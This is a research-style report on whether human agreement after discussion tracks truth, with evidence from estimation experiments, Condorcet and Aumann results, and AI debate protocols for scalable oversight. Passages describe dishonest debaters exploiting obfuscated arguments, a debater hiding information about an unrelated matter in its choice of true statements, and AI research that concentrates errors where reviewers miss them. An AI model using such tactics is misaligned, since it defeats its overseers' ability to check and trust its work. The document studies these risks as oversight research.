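# Does idealized human agreement track the truth? Evidence from questions with known answers

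## The question and how it can be tested

Idealized agreement is the view that people would share if they had more information, time, reflection and discussion than they usually get. Under some proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence, an AI should do what people would approve of in those conditions. Whether this kind of agreement is accurate is partly an empirical question. Many questions have answers that someone already knows or will learn later, and researchers can use them to score the answers people reach after discussion.

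A laboratory experiment in Zurich shows the difficulty. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in groups of twelve, asked them six factual questions about Switzerland and paid them for close guesses. The median first guess for the number of inhabitants Zurich gained in 2006 was 10,000, and the true figure was 10,067. The median first guess for the number of assaults officially recorded that year was 4,000, and the true figure was 9,272, an error too large to earn any money. On four of the six questions, the students in each group then saw one another's estimates, or the average, before guessing again. Overall, the estimates converged and the students grew more confident. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, reanalysed the data and found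 that when students saw every individual estimate, the centre of the group's estimates stayed about the same while the spread shrank by roughly a third on a logarithmic scale.

So a group that starts near 10,000 on the Zurich question converges on the right number, while a group that starts near 4,000 on the assaults question converges on a wrong one. In either group, a student would see the others' guesses move closer to her own and would feel surer. Nobody learned the true figure until after the fifth and last guess.

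*A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (Sherif, 1935) reports an older experiment in which the correct answer was even clearer. People in a dark room watched a point of light and estimated how far it moved. The light never moved, but a fixed light seems to wander when nothing else is visible, and Sherif had told them it would move. In one group of three, the members' median estimates differed by as much as 6.84 inches when each sat alone, but by at most 0.19 inches by their third session together. Only about a quarter of Sherif's subjects thought the others had influenced them.

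### Terms

In this report, ground truth means an answer that does not depend on the people being tested and that someone can use to score them, immediately or later. For Sherif's light, the ground truth is zero movement. Convergence means that the spread of opinions narrows, whether or not they move towards the truth. Opinions converge on the Swiss questions and on Sherif's light. Idealized approval means the verdict people would give on a particular action or answer under the improved conditions that define idealized agreement, when someone uses that verdict as a standard for an AI.

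People track the truth when they not only give the right answer but give it because it is right, so that a different truth would have produced a different answer. The median answer for Zurich's new inhabitants was 10,000, a round number that a crowd could reach for reasons unrelated to Zurich. One good answer therefore can't show that a group tracks the truth, but several can help. The six medians that Lorenz and colleagues collected are in the same order as the six true values, from population density (median 130, true value 184) up to Zurich's new inhabitants, so the students' answers did vary with the facts. But all six medians were too low, by 0.7% to 61%. This is a shared error, one that members of a group have in common, and averaging cannot remove it.

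In Sherif's *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, seven people each sat in a dark room with an accomplice and judged how far a light had moved, although it was stationary. The accomplice kept his own estimates close to a figure agreed beforehand, which rose from 2 inches with the first person to 8 with the last. The unsuspecting people's median estimates rose in step, from 3.4 inches to 7.4.

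### Why it matters for AI, and who has been asked

People cannot check some AI work directly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many decisions with several defensible options. It also has requirements that nobody wrote down, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then choosing the most surprising one to analyse. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished product. Some schemes therefore rely instead on the verdict that people would reach with more help, time or argument. The mathematics of one such scheme represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns the human verdict on a question. The proofs assume that this verdict is correct, so if it is wrong, the scheme's answer is wrong even though the proofs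 are valid.

Much of the evidence comes from four procedures. One is the Delphi panel, in which anonymous experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Dalkey tested the technique at the RAND Corporation and, in *The Delphi Method* (1969), took the median of the last round as the group's answer, so the members never had to agree outright.

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting probability judgments from experts and combining them. The organisers can include seed questions, whose answers they know and the experts do not, and score each expert on those.

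In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. When a contract that pays one dollar trades at 70 cents, observers read the price as a probability of 70%.

In a debate, two advocates, often AI models, argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Experimenters compare debate with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes consultancy as a set-up in which a single model argues to the judge unopposed and has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

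### Three questions for every study

1. Does the procedure beat the independent average?
2. Does closer agreement predict smaller error?
3. Does more idealization (time, information, discussion) bring answers nearer the truth?

The independent average is the mean, median or majority of judgments that people make without contact. It is the right baseline because it is easy to obtain and because beating the typical member of a group is no achievement. Dalkey shows that the median is always at least as accurate as half the group, even without discussion. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who guessed below the median, about half the group, is further from the truth than the median is. The same holds with the sides reversed.

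A study's result can depend on which average it uses. On the assaults question, the students' median was 4,000 and their geometric mean (the average taken on a logarithmic scale) was 6,039. Their ordinary mean was 135,051 because a few enormous guesses raised it. A procedure that returned 20,000 would be much more accurate than the ordinary mean but less accurate than the median or the geometric mean.

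People may also improve just by answering twice, which would distort the comparison. To control for this, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked an audience of 5,180 people the same eight questions twice and had groups of five discuss only four of them in between. On the undiscussed questions, answering again cut the error of the averaged answers by less than 3%, while discussion cut it by much more. This result conflicts with the Zurich one, and *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the wider literature as conflicting too, so it matters what each study compared.

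There are two separate questions about agreement and error. The first is whether, in a single round of independent answers, people are closer to the truth on the questions where they happen to agree. The second is whether a group's error falls to match as its members come to agree more. In Dalkey's student panels, the answer was roughly yes to the first and no to the second. Wide disagreement on the first round went with large average error, but after the students had seen the group's median and quartiles, a given amount of agreement went with more error than before. Agreement after conferring may therefore not be the same kind of evidence as agreement among people who have not conferred, and a reader who sees only the final spread of answers cannot tell which kind it is.

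Nobody has observed a panel with full information and unlimited time, so the case for idealized agreement has to extrapolate from ordinary conditions and the somewhat better ones that an experimenter can arrange. How much accuracy improves as conditions improve therefore matters more than how accurate the panel is to begin with. A panel that does poorly but improves steadily with each hour and each document supports the case more strongly than one that does well and then stalls. Accuracy may also rise and then fall. In one of Dalkey's experiments, the answers were most accurate in the second of four rounds and got worse after that.

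Time, information and discussion are also separate factors, and few experiments vary all three. The Zurich students saw numbers but heard no reasons. Navajas and colleagues object that experiments of this design leave out deliberation altogether, which seems fair. The Zurich result shows something about how people respond to each other's conclusions, but much less about how they respond to each other's arguments.

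### Where the answer key comes from

Researchers get ground truth in three ways, and each has its own blind spots.

Sometimes the organisers know the answer beforehand. Dalkey used almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, because his students could estimate the answers without knowing them and the answers could be checked in a reference book. However, a participant may already know the answer. In debate experiments, the judge may have seen it before, and if the judge is an AI model, it may have been in the training data. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the usual control, a condition in which judges see the question and the candidate answers but no debate.

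A harder problem to solve is that almanac questions are chosen to have known answers, whereas people convene panels for questions that don't. Dalkey raised this doubt himself, though he thought that short-range predictions behaved much like almanac questions and wanted more controlled exercises to confirm it. The answer key can also be subtly wrong. The figure of 9,272 assaults counts only those that Swiss authorities registered, so it is a fair key only because the question said "officially registered". Without those words, a student who correctly allowed for unreported assaults would lose marks.

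Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets use questions that later events will answer, so nobody can look up the answer when making a forecast. But researchers have to wait for those events, so they tend to choose questions that will resolve within months and on terms that nobody will dispute. A single outcome is also weak evidence about whether a probability was right: if an event that a panel called 70% likely doesn't happen, 70% may still have been the right estimate. A forecast can also change the outcome. Lorenz and colleagues mention election polls that change a party's popularity and gloomy climate predictions that lead governments to act. If people heed a warning and prevent what it predicted, the forecast is recorded as a mistake.

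Sometimes later research establishes the answer, for instance when a large trial tests a treatment that a profession had long endorsed. This is the only way to score agreement on slow and difficult questions, which are closest to the ones that matter here. It is also the weakest kind of answer key. The later researchers may have trained under the people they are checking, and may rely on the same instruments and assumptions, so an error can pass unnoticed from the old consensus to the new one. They also choose what to re-examine. If they mostly pick claims that already look doubtful, the share they overturn will overstate how often the profession was wrong. The deepest errors will never be counted if researchers avoid the claims that everyone takes for granted.

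Questions of value have no accepted key of any of these kinds, so evidence about factual questions reaches them only by analogy.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A numerical estimate can be scored by its distance from the true answer, but scoring a probability takes more care. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. For forecasts *p* and outcomes *x* on *n* questions, it is the sum of (*p* − *x*)² divided by *n*.

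The score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, whose paper *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) worked through ten forecasts of rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who had said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with a score of (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.095, because they distinguished wet occasions from dry ones. (Both scores are half of Brier's, because his version also counted the matching forecasts of no rain.) A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing about the particular case.

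Brier wanted a score that nobody could improve by hedging or bluffing. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 30% does best, on average, by saying 30%. This makes the score useful for groups that talk, because it gets worse when confidence rises without a matching gain in accuracy, as Lorenz and colleagues observed. If a panel starts at 30% on each of Brier's ten occasions, talks without learning anything new, and ends at 5% each time, its score goes from 0.21 to (3 × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05²) / 10 = 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 that anybody can get by saying "50%" every time.

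## What theorems say about agreement and truth

### Majority votes

The oldest theorem on the subject is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter is right with the same probability *p*, that *p* is greater than one half, and that the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority in a group of three or more voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) is right more often than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

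If each voter has probability *p* = 0.6 of being right, the majority in a group of three is right with probability 0.648. This is the probability that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). The probability of a correct majority rises to about 0.75 with eleven voters and about 0.98 with 101. When *p* is below one half, larger groups do worse. If *p* = 0.4, the probability falls from 0.35 with three voters to 0.25 with eleven and about 0.02 with 101.

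Condorcet's theorem covers majority votes among people who do not confer, but it also gives a benchmark for discussion. Suppose eleven people each have a 60% chance of being right. If they vote without conferring, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If they talk until they are unanimous, the group is right exactly as often as each member is, because they all give the same answer. The discussion therefore has to raise each member's accuracy from 60% to above 75% to do better than the vote.

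The probability *p* also has to be above one half on the question at hand, and a good average record does not guarantee that. For example, voters might be right 90% of the time on half of all questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where a clue misleads them. Each voter is then right 60% of the time on average. A majority of eleven such voters is almost always right on the easy questions but is right on only 8% of the misleading ones, so overall it is right 54% of the time, less often than a single voter.

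### Errors that people share

The voters in that example err together although they never talk, because the same clue misleads them all. For numerical estimates, a short formula gives the cost. Suppose that *k* people each estimate a quantity, that each person's error has variance *s*², and that the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. The variance of the summed errors is *ks*² plus another *rs*² for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

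*s*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If *r* is zero, the variance of the average is *s*²/*k*, as it is for *k* independent judges. If *r* = 0.2, the variance for a hundred judges is 0.208*s*², which is what 4.8 independent judges would give. Ten judges are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, so the other ninety add the equivalent of only about 1.2 more. However many judges there are, the variance never falls below that of 1/*r* independent judges, which here is five. If everyone's estimate also has the same constant bias *b*, the expected squared error increases by *b*², whatever the size of the group.

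Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured this correlation in juries of AI models. They asked a language model which of two answers was better, sampled its verdict several times and took the majority. On LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for models from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula, unlimited votes from one model are equivalent to less than 1.1 independent votes for Qwen3 and about 1.5 for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. High correlation is expected when every juror is the same model, but juries that mixed different models were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect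 this: shared weights, data and training processes may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones.

Under this formula, more information can also make a group's average less accurate, because people often receive the same information. If a hundred judges with *s*² = 1 and *r* = 0.2 all receive one briefing that halves *s*² but raises *r* to 0.5, each judge becomes much more accurate, but the variance of their average rises from 0.208 to 0.253.

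### Why individuals improve when a group converges

A second piece of arithmetic explains why an experiment can report that discussion made people more accurate when the group learned nothing. Call the guesses *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, their mean *m* and the truth *t*. Each person's error splits into two parts:

*x*ᵢ − *t* = (*x*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Square both sides and average over the group. The cross term 2(*x*ᵢ − *m*)(*m* − *t*) averages to zero, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. What remains, after rearranging, is

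(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − *t*)² − average of (*x*ᵢ − *m*)²

In words, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the spread. This holds for any set of guesses, even if they are not independent or skilled. It also holds for probabilities when *t* is 1 or 0, so the Brier score of an averaged forecast is the average Brier score minus the spread of the forecasts.

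Suppose three people guess 10, 20 and 60, and the truth is 40. Their squared errors are 900, 400 and 400, which average 567. The mean guess is 30, and the squared distances from it are 400, 100 and 900, which average 467. The difference between the two averages is 100, which equals the squared error of the mean guess, (30 − 40)². If all three people then adopt the mean, each person's squared error drops to 100, and an experimenter who tracked individuals would report a large gain, even though the group's answer is still 30.

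If all three instead settle on 20, the average squared error still falls, from 567 to 400, but the group's answer moves from 10 units off to 20 units off. So the average member can improve while the group gets worse. To beat the independent average, a discussion has to move the centre of the group's opinions closer to the truth, which closing the gaps between members does not do by itself.

### Rational people who exchange opinions

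Better reasoners might do more than drift towards a mean. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann considers two people with a common prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities to everything before either saw any private evidence. Each then sees different evidence and updates correctly. Aumann proved that if their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), those probabilities must be equal.

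In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed how the two people would reach agreement. They take turns announcing their current probability. Each announcement rules out some of the evidence the speaker might have seen, and the listener updates on what is left. If each could have seen only finitely many things, they agree after finitely many rounds, without ever describing their evidence. Scott Aaronson later proved a bound on how much they need to communicate, which depends on how closely they want to agree and not on how much they know (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, 2021).

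Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Frongillo and colleagues give an example that reduces to two fair coins. Alice and Bob each see a different coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Alice sees heads. Bob's coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so she says 50%. She would have said the same if she had seen tails, so Bob learns nothing from her answer, and she likewise learns nothing from his. They agree immediately, their agreement is common knowledge, and exchanging more probabilities won't change their estimates. If they had told each other what they saw, they would both have been certain, and their Brier score would have been 0 instead of 0.25.

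The same two people get the right answer when the question is instead how many of the coins show heads. Alice's estimate is 1.5 if she sees heads and 0.5 if she sees tails, so Bob can work out her coin from her answer and add his own.

Frongillo and colleagues trace the difference to whether the two pieces of evidence are substitutes. Roughly, they are substitutes if Alice's evidence helps someone who already has Bob's no more than it helps someone who doesn't. The coins in the matching question are not substitutes, because seeing Alice's coin cuts the expected squared error by 0.25 for someone who has seen Bob's and by nothing for someone who hasn't. Frongillo and colleagues proved that when the evidence consists of substitutes at every stage of the conversation, two rational people who nearly agree must both be close to the estimate they would make with all their evidence pooled. *Collaborative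 Prediction* (2025) gives similar guarantees under a weaker condition.

Traders also reveal their opinions without describing their evidence, and in 2012 Michael Ostrovsky found the corresponding condition for markets. He called a contract separable if no common prior could make every trader value it at the same price, whatever each has seen, when its true value might differ from that price. In equilibrium, the price of a separable contract converges on the value implied by the traders' pooled information, even though each trader is only trying to make money. A contract that pays one dollar if two coins match is not separable. With fair coins it trades at 50 cents, and nobody who has seen only one coin has a reason to buy or sell.

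The example depends on the coins' exact odds. If both coins are known to land heads 60% of the time, Alice says 60% after heads and 40% after tails, so Bob can tell how her coin landed. If they land heads 50.1% of the time, she says 50.1% or 49.9%, and Bob can no longer tell if she rounds to a whole number, as people do. Exchanging evidence is safer, but the students in the Zurich experiment could not do that.

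All of these results have two limits. First, they assume a common prior and flawless updating, which is demanding, though *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026) describes newer protocols that replace the common prior with conditions on calibration. The second limit matters more here. Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement implies accuracy, but they define "accuracy" as closeness to the pooled estimate. If all the evidence anyone has is misleading, the pooled estimate is wrong and the theorem still holds.

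### Averaging when some people count for more

Most people do not update like Aumann's reasoners. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson studied a simpler rule, in which each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the opinions of the people she listens to, usually including herself. If the network is connected well enough, everyone ends up with the same opinion, a weighted average of their initial opinions. A person's weight in that average is her influence, which depends on who listens to her and how influential those listeners are.

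Golub and Jackson assumed that starting opinions scatter independently around the truth. They then proved that as a group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero.

That can fail in a group with a moderator. Suppose every other member gives half her weight to the moderator's opinion and half to her own, while the moderator gives half his weight to his own opinion and divides the rest equally among the others. His first guess then has a weight of exactly one half in the final consensus, whether the group has ten members or ten thousand. If the truth is 40, the others' first guesses average 40, and the moderator's first guess is 60, everybody converges on 50. With ten thousand members, a simple average of the first guesses would have been almost exactly right.

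A Delphi panel limits this kind of influence because its members see only an anonymous summary. But if their starting opinions share an error, giving each opinion equal weight preserves it.

### How a debate shrinks a question

The models so far concern people who each hold part of the answer. The theory of AI debate concerns a judge who cannot check the answer and two advocates who can. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides who wins, and each system tries to maximise its chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they call an empirical matter.

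Their example is counting primes. A judge who can test whether one number is prime cannot test a billion numbers, but she can referee two advocates who disagree about the total. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six.

1. Alice has to split her total between the numbers up to 8, which contain four primes, and those from 9 to 16, which contain two. To reach seven she must lie about one half. She says four and three.
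2. Bob disputes the second half. Alice has to split her three between 9–12 and 13–16, which contain one prime each. She says one and two.
3. Bob disputes 13–16. Alice says that there is one prime in 13–14, which is true, and one in 15–16, which is false.
4. Bob disputes 15–16, and Alice says that the prime is 15.
5. The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

The judge did some addition and tested one number. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have lost no matter what he disputed.

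Irving and colleagues generalised this by replacing the human with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If such a program only checks a proposed answer, it can settle the class of problems called NP. If it judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle PSPACE, which is every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. They offer this as an analogy for human judges. The theorem covers perfect play before a judge that applies a fixed rule, and nobody knows whether people judge well enough for it to apply to them.

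### Debaters with limited computing power

Bob won the game about primes because he knew how many primes each half contained. For very large ranges, working out those counts takes far more computation than any real system could perform. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited time.

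They also explicitly modelled human judgment as a black-box oracle. Their motivating task is drafting a long legal contract, where they write that "correctness is defined by human judgement". In the simplest version of the protocol, Alice writes out her whole argument, including every human judgment it depends on, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. A human judges only that step, however long the argument is, and the verdict decides the debate. If the conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by predicting what a human would say about each step.

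Under the theorem, if people could confirm an answer by checking every step of a very long argument, then a debate can confirm it with a little human judgment. The exhaustive check is a form of idealized approval, and debate is a way to learn its result without carrying it out. The theorem does not show that the exhaustive check would be right, because that is assumed by definition in the model.

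Human verdicts also vary from person to person, and the second version of the protocol allows for this. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. She has to state the probability that a human would see the flaw, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. Her best answer is therefore a forecast of what the raters will say, and whether the study really is flawed matters only if it affects their judgments.

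This version requires that a small change in the oracle's probabilities not change the outcome too much. *K* is the largest ratio of the change in the outcome to the change in the probabilities, and the number of human judgments grows with *K*². For a fixed *K*, that number doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it is large. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol requires millions of human judgments on the disputed step.

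A bigger practical problem is that Alice has to write out the argument in full. The argument would be much shorter if the debaters split claims only where someone disputes them, as in the game about primes, but a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can quickly check that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is lying somewhere, but he can't tell where, so he will probably dispute a true statement and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

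Prover-estimator debate, which dates from 2025, changes Bob's task. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice must then pick a sub-claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false, neither debater knows which, and Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is only ten percentage points out. If she repeats this at the next level, he is one point out. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she earns almost nothing.

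This protects the judge against false arguments but also rejects some true ones. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims make only small changes in the probability of the conclusion. Another difficulty is Bob's workload, whose bound contains the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*) for *q* sub-claims. With ten sub-claims, that factor is already over ten billion.

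Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a topic support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers as supportive. Bob can then pick at random from the papers she calls supportive and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a misreported one (1/6 divided by 2/3). If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single misreported paper could overturn the result, so Bob can win by pointing out that her argument is too sensitive to error.

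When claims rest on further claims, the chances of catching a lie at each level multiply. With five levels like the first example, one run of the debate catches a lie with probability at least (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024, and about 3,000 runs catch it 95% of the time. If each claim rests on 99 papers, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgments. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do fundamentally better. Mathematicians have stronger methods for checking computations, but those require access to the code being run, which nobody has for human judgment.

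### What the judge has to read, and what else she learns

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is about how little the judge needs to read. A calculation might be a circuit of about a million simple gates, each of which combines two inputs into one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge can decide the whole dispute by reading 23 bits: the gate's 20-bit address and Alice's values for its output and two inputs. Doubling the size of the calculation adds one bit. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it shows how small the judge's burden can be in principle.

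Even when a debate reaches the correct verdict, a debater may have chosen its statements for some purpose of its own, because it can usually win with many different true statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that a debater can use this choice to convey information about an unrelated matter without harming its chances of winning.

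### If the human verdict is wrong

Suppose every available judge believes that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are up to 100, and the true number is 25. If Alice says 25, Bob disputes the range that contains 91 and keeps narrowing it until the judge looks at 91 alone. The judge calls it prime and declares Bob the winner, so the surviving answer is 26. The theorem still holds, because 26 is correct relative to the oracle. Better debaters would only reach 26 more reliably, and more judges would not help because they all make the same mistake.

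It is fair to reply that in a real debate, Alice could ask the judge to multiply 7 by 13. The main hope for debate is that people who are wrong about a large claim may still be right about the smaller claims it breaks into. Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* argues more generally that if people are systematically wrong about some questions, the procedure has to reach its answer through other questions. Arithmetic offers many such questions, but it is less clear that the same is true of mistaken moral convictions. Irving and colleagues wondered in 2018 whether a debate could argue people out of one. They also cite evidence of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes.

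The stability condition gives a rough idea of how much damage smaller errors can do. In the example with two thirds of the papers, the error rate can grow up to fourfold from the sub-claims to the conclusion. If the judge is wrong about 2% of the smallest claims, up to 8% of the claims one level up may be wrong, and up to 32% of those above them. At the next level the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the error rate. These are worst cases, in which the errors fall where they do the most harm. Independent errors would mostly cancel in a majority vote, as in Condorcet's theorem.

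Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the oracle is likely to be flawed in practice, and leave open what happens when it answers some questions wrongly. Two later proposals deal with a limited share of errors. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) drop the second debater because they doubt that two AI systems will be equally able or that one of them will be truthful. Their method works on computations whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change, so a judge can spot-check a few answers. To make a task robust in this way, they suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This removes errors that vary with the wording or the person, but not errors that most people make however the question is worded, such as taking 91 for a prime.

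Irving's own proposal keeps the debate but lets Bob overwrite the human answers to some small fraction, ε, of the questions. Alice wins only if her argument survives these changes. With ideal players, she wins exactly when she has an argument that holds up even if people are wrong about that fraction of the questions.

The fraction depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters pick the questions that help them win, and for a dishonest debater those are the questions that people get wrong. A debate could take place almost entirely within that 1%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes the same pressure in AI-generated research, where optimisation concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. An error rate measured on ordinary questions is therefore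 a poor guide to the error rate in a debate.

Commenting on Irving's post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's verdicts. Irving suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". He also suggested comparing ordinary verdicts with those of larger teams that have more expertise and time. That comparison measures error only if the larger teams are closer to the truth, which can be checked only on questions with known answers.

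## Laboratory groups answering questions with known answers

### Dalkey's students

In 1968, Dalkey paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer almanac questions, such as how many suicides the United States had reported the year before. His groups had between 11 and 30 members and usually answered 20 questions. Each student first answered alone. Dalkey then showed the group its median and quartiles (the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers), and everyone answered again. The students received no outside information, so any improvement had to come from what they already knew between them.

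First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After the feedback, the answers were much closer together and the medians were slightly better. Over 220 questions, the median moved towards the truth on 89, stayed the same on 80 and moved away on 51. When the median changed, it moved in the right direction 64% of the time. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and none of the eleven groups had more losses than gains. The effect looks real, but the median still got worse on nearly a quarter of the questions.

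In the first round, groups in closer agreement were more accurate on average, but only weakly so. The correlation between a group's spread and the error of its median was 0.26, which Dalkey called "not high enough to be interesting". Spread accounted for about 7% of the variation in error (0.26 squared). Agreement therefore indicated fairly well how accurate groups were across a whole class of questions, but it was a poor guide to whether a group had got a particular one right.

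In several experiments, the students also rated their confidence or competence, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. The students who rated themselves highest were never more accurate as a subgroup than the whole group, but the group's average rating for a question was related to its error on that question. On the 15 questions where first answers were closest together and the average rating was at least 3, the median was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.15. Where ratings were just as high but answers were much more spread out, the factor was about 2.6. Agreement and confidence together were therefore quite informative, as long as nobody had conferred.

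Feedback weakened the connection between spread and error because it reduced the spread much more than the error. Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred".

### Holdouts and swingers

It is not obvious why the median should improve at all, because it changes only if somebody crosses it.

Dalkey's explanation divides each group into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and swingers, who changed it. The holdouts tended to start near the median and to be more accurate than the swingers. This is enough to improve the group's answer, which is easiest to see with averages. Suppose the truth is 40. Three holdouts guess 36 and three swingers guess 20, so the mean is 28. Each swinger then moves halfway to the mean, from 20 to 24. The new mean is 30, and the group's error has fallen from 12 to 10.

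The swingers' behaviour didn't depend on the truth. If the truth had been 20, the same moves would have taken the group from 8 off to 10 off. The group improves only because the people who stay put are nearer the right answer. Even if the swingers keep moving towards the mean forever, the group gets no further than 36, because convergence can't move it past the people who stay put.

But convergence alone cannot explain why, in Dalkey's data, the number of cases in which the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts rose from 94 on the first round to 125 on the second. Dalkey also found that among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. He compared this to two forces pulling on each student, one towards the median and a much weaker one towards the true answer. He could not say how the pull towards the truth worked, but he thought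 that the students had some information they had not used in their first answers and that the second round led them to use it.

This weaker force, the pull of the truth, is what matters for idealized agreement. It has to grow as conditions improve if more discussion is to lead people to the truth and not only to each other. Dalkey tried several ways to strengthen it.

### Reasons, time and facts

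In one experiment with twenty questions, exchanging reasons did not make answers more accurate. Students whose second answers fell outside the middle half of the group's first answers had to give their reasons, and everyone saw a summary of these before answering a third time. A control group saw only medians and quartiles. Later evidence is more favourable. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), by Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, cites work by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which both statistics and arguments improved accuracy compared with no feedback.

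Rethinking alone did no better. One group answered again after 24 hours without any feedback, and its median improved on nine questions, worsened on nine and stayed the same on two. Another group waited half an hour, and its median improved on four questions and worsened on seven. Dalkey contrasted this with a "definite improvement" once the same groups saw feedback. The half-hour group did then improve on nine questions and worsen on five, but the group that had waited a day improved on six and worsened on six. With so few questions, these experiments can rule out a large benefit from rethinking alone, but not a small one.

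Dalkey gave students 15, 30, 60 or 120 seconds per question, and the average error was lowest at about 30 seconds. Fifteen seconds was barely enough to read the question and write an answer. Beyond 30 seconds, more thought seemed to make the estimates worse. One question asked how many votes John F. Kennedy won in Texas in 1960, and a student might consider the state's population, its Democratic leanings, its conservatism and Kennedy's Catholicism. Apparently there is a limit to how many such considerations people can usefully combine in their heads. Dalkey warned that the figure did not apply to more complex estimates or to people absorbing new information, so it is not a reason to limit expert panels to half a minute. But it does show that more time does not always improve accuracy, even on an easy-looking question with a definite answer.

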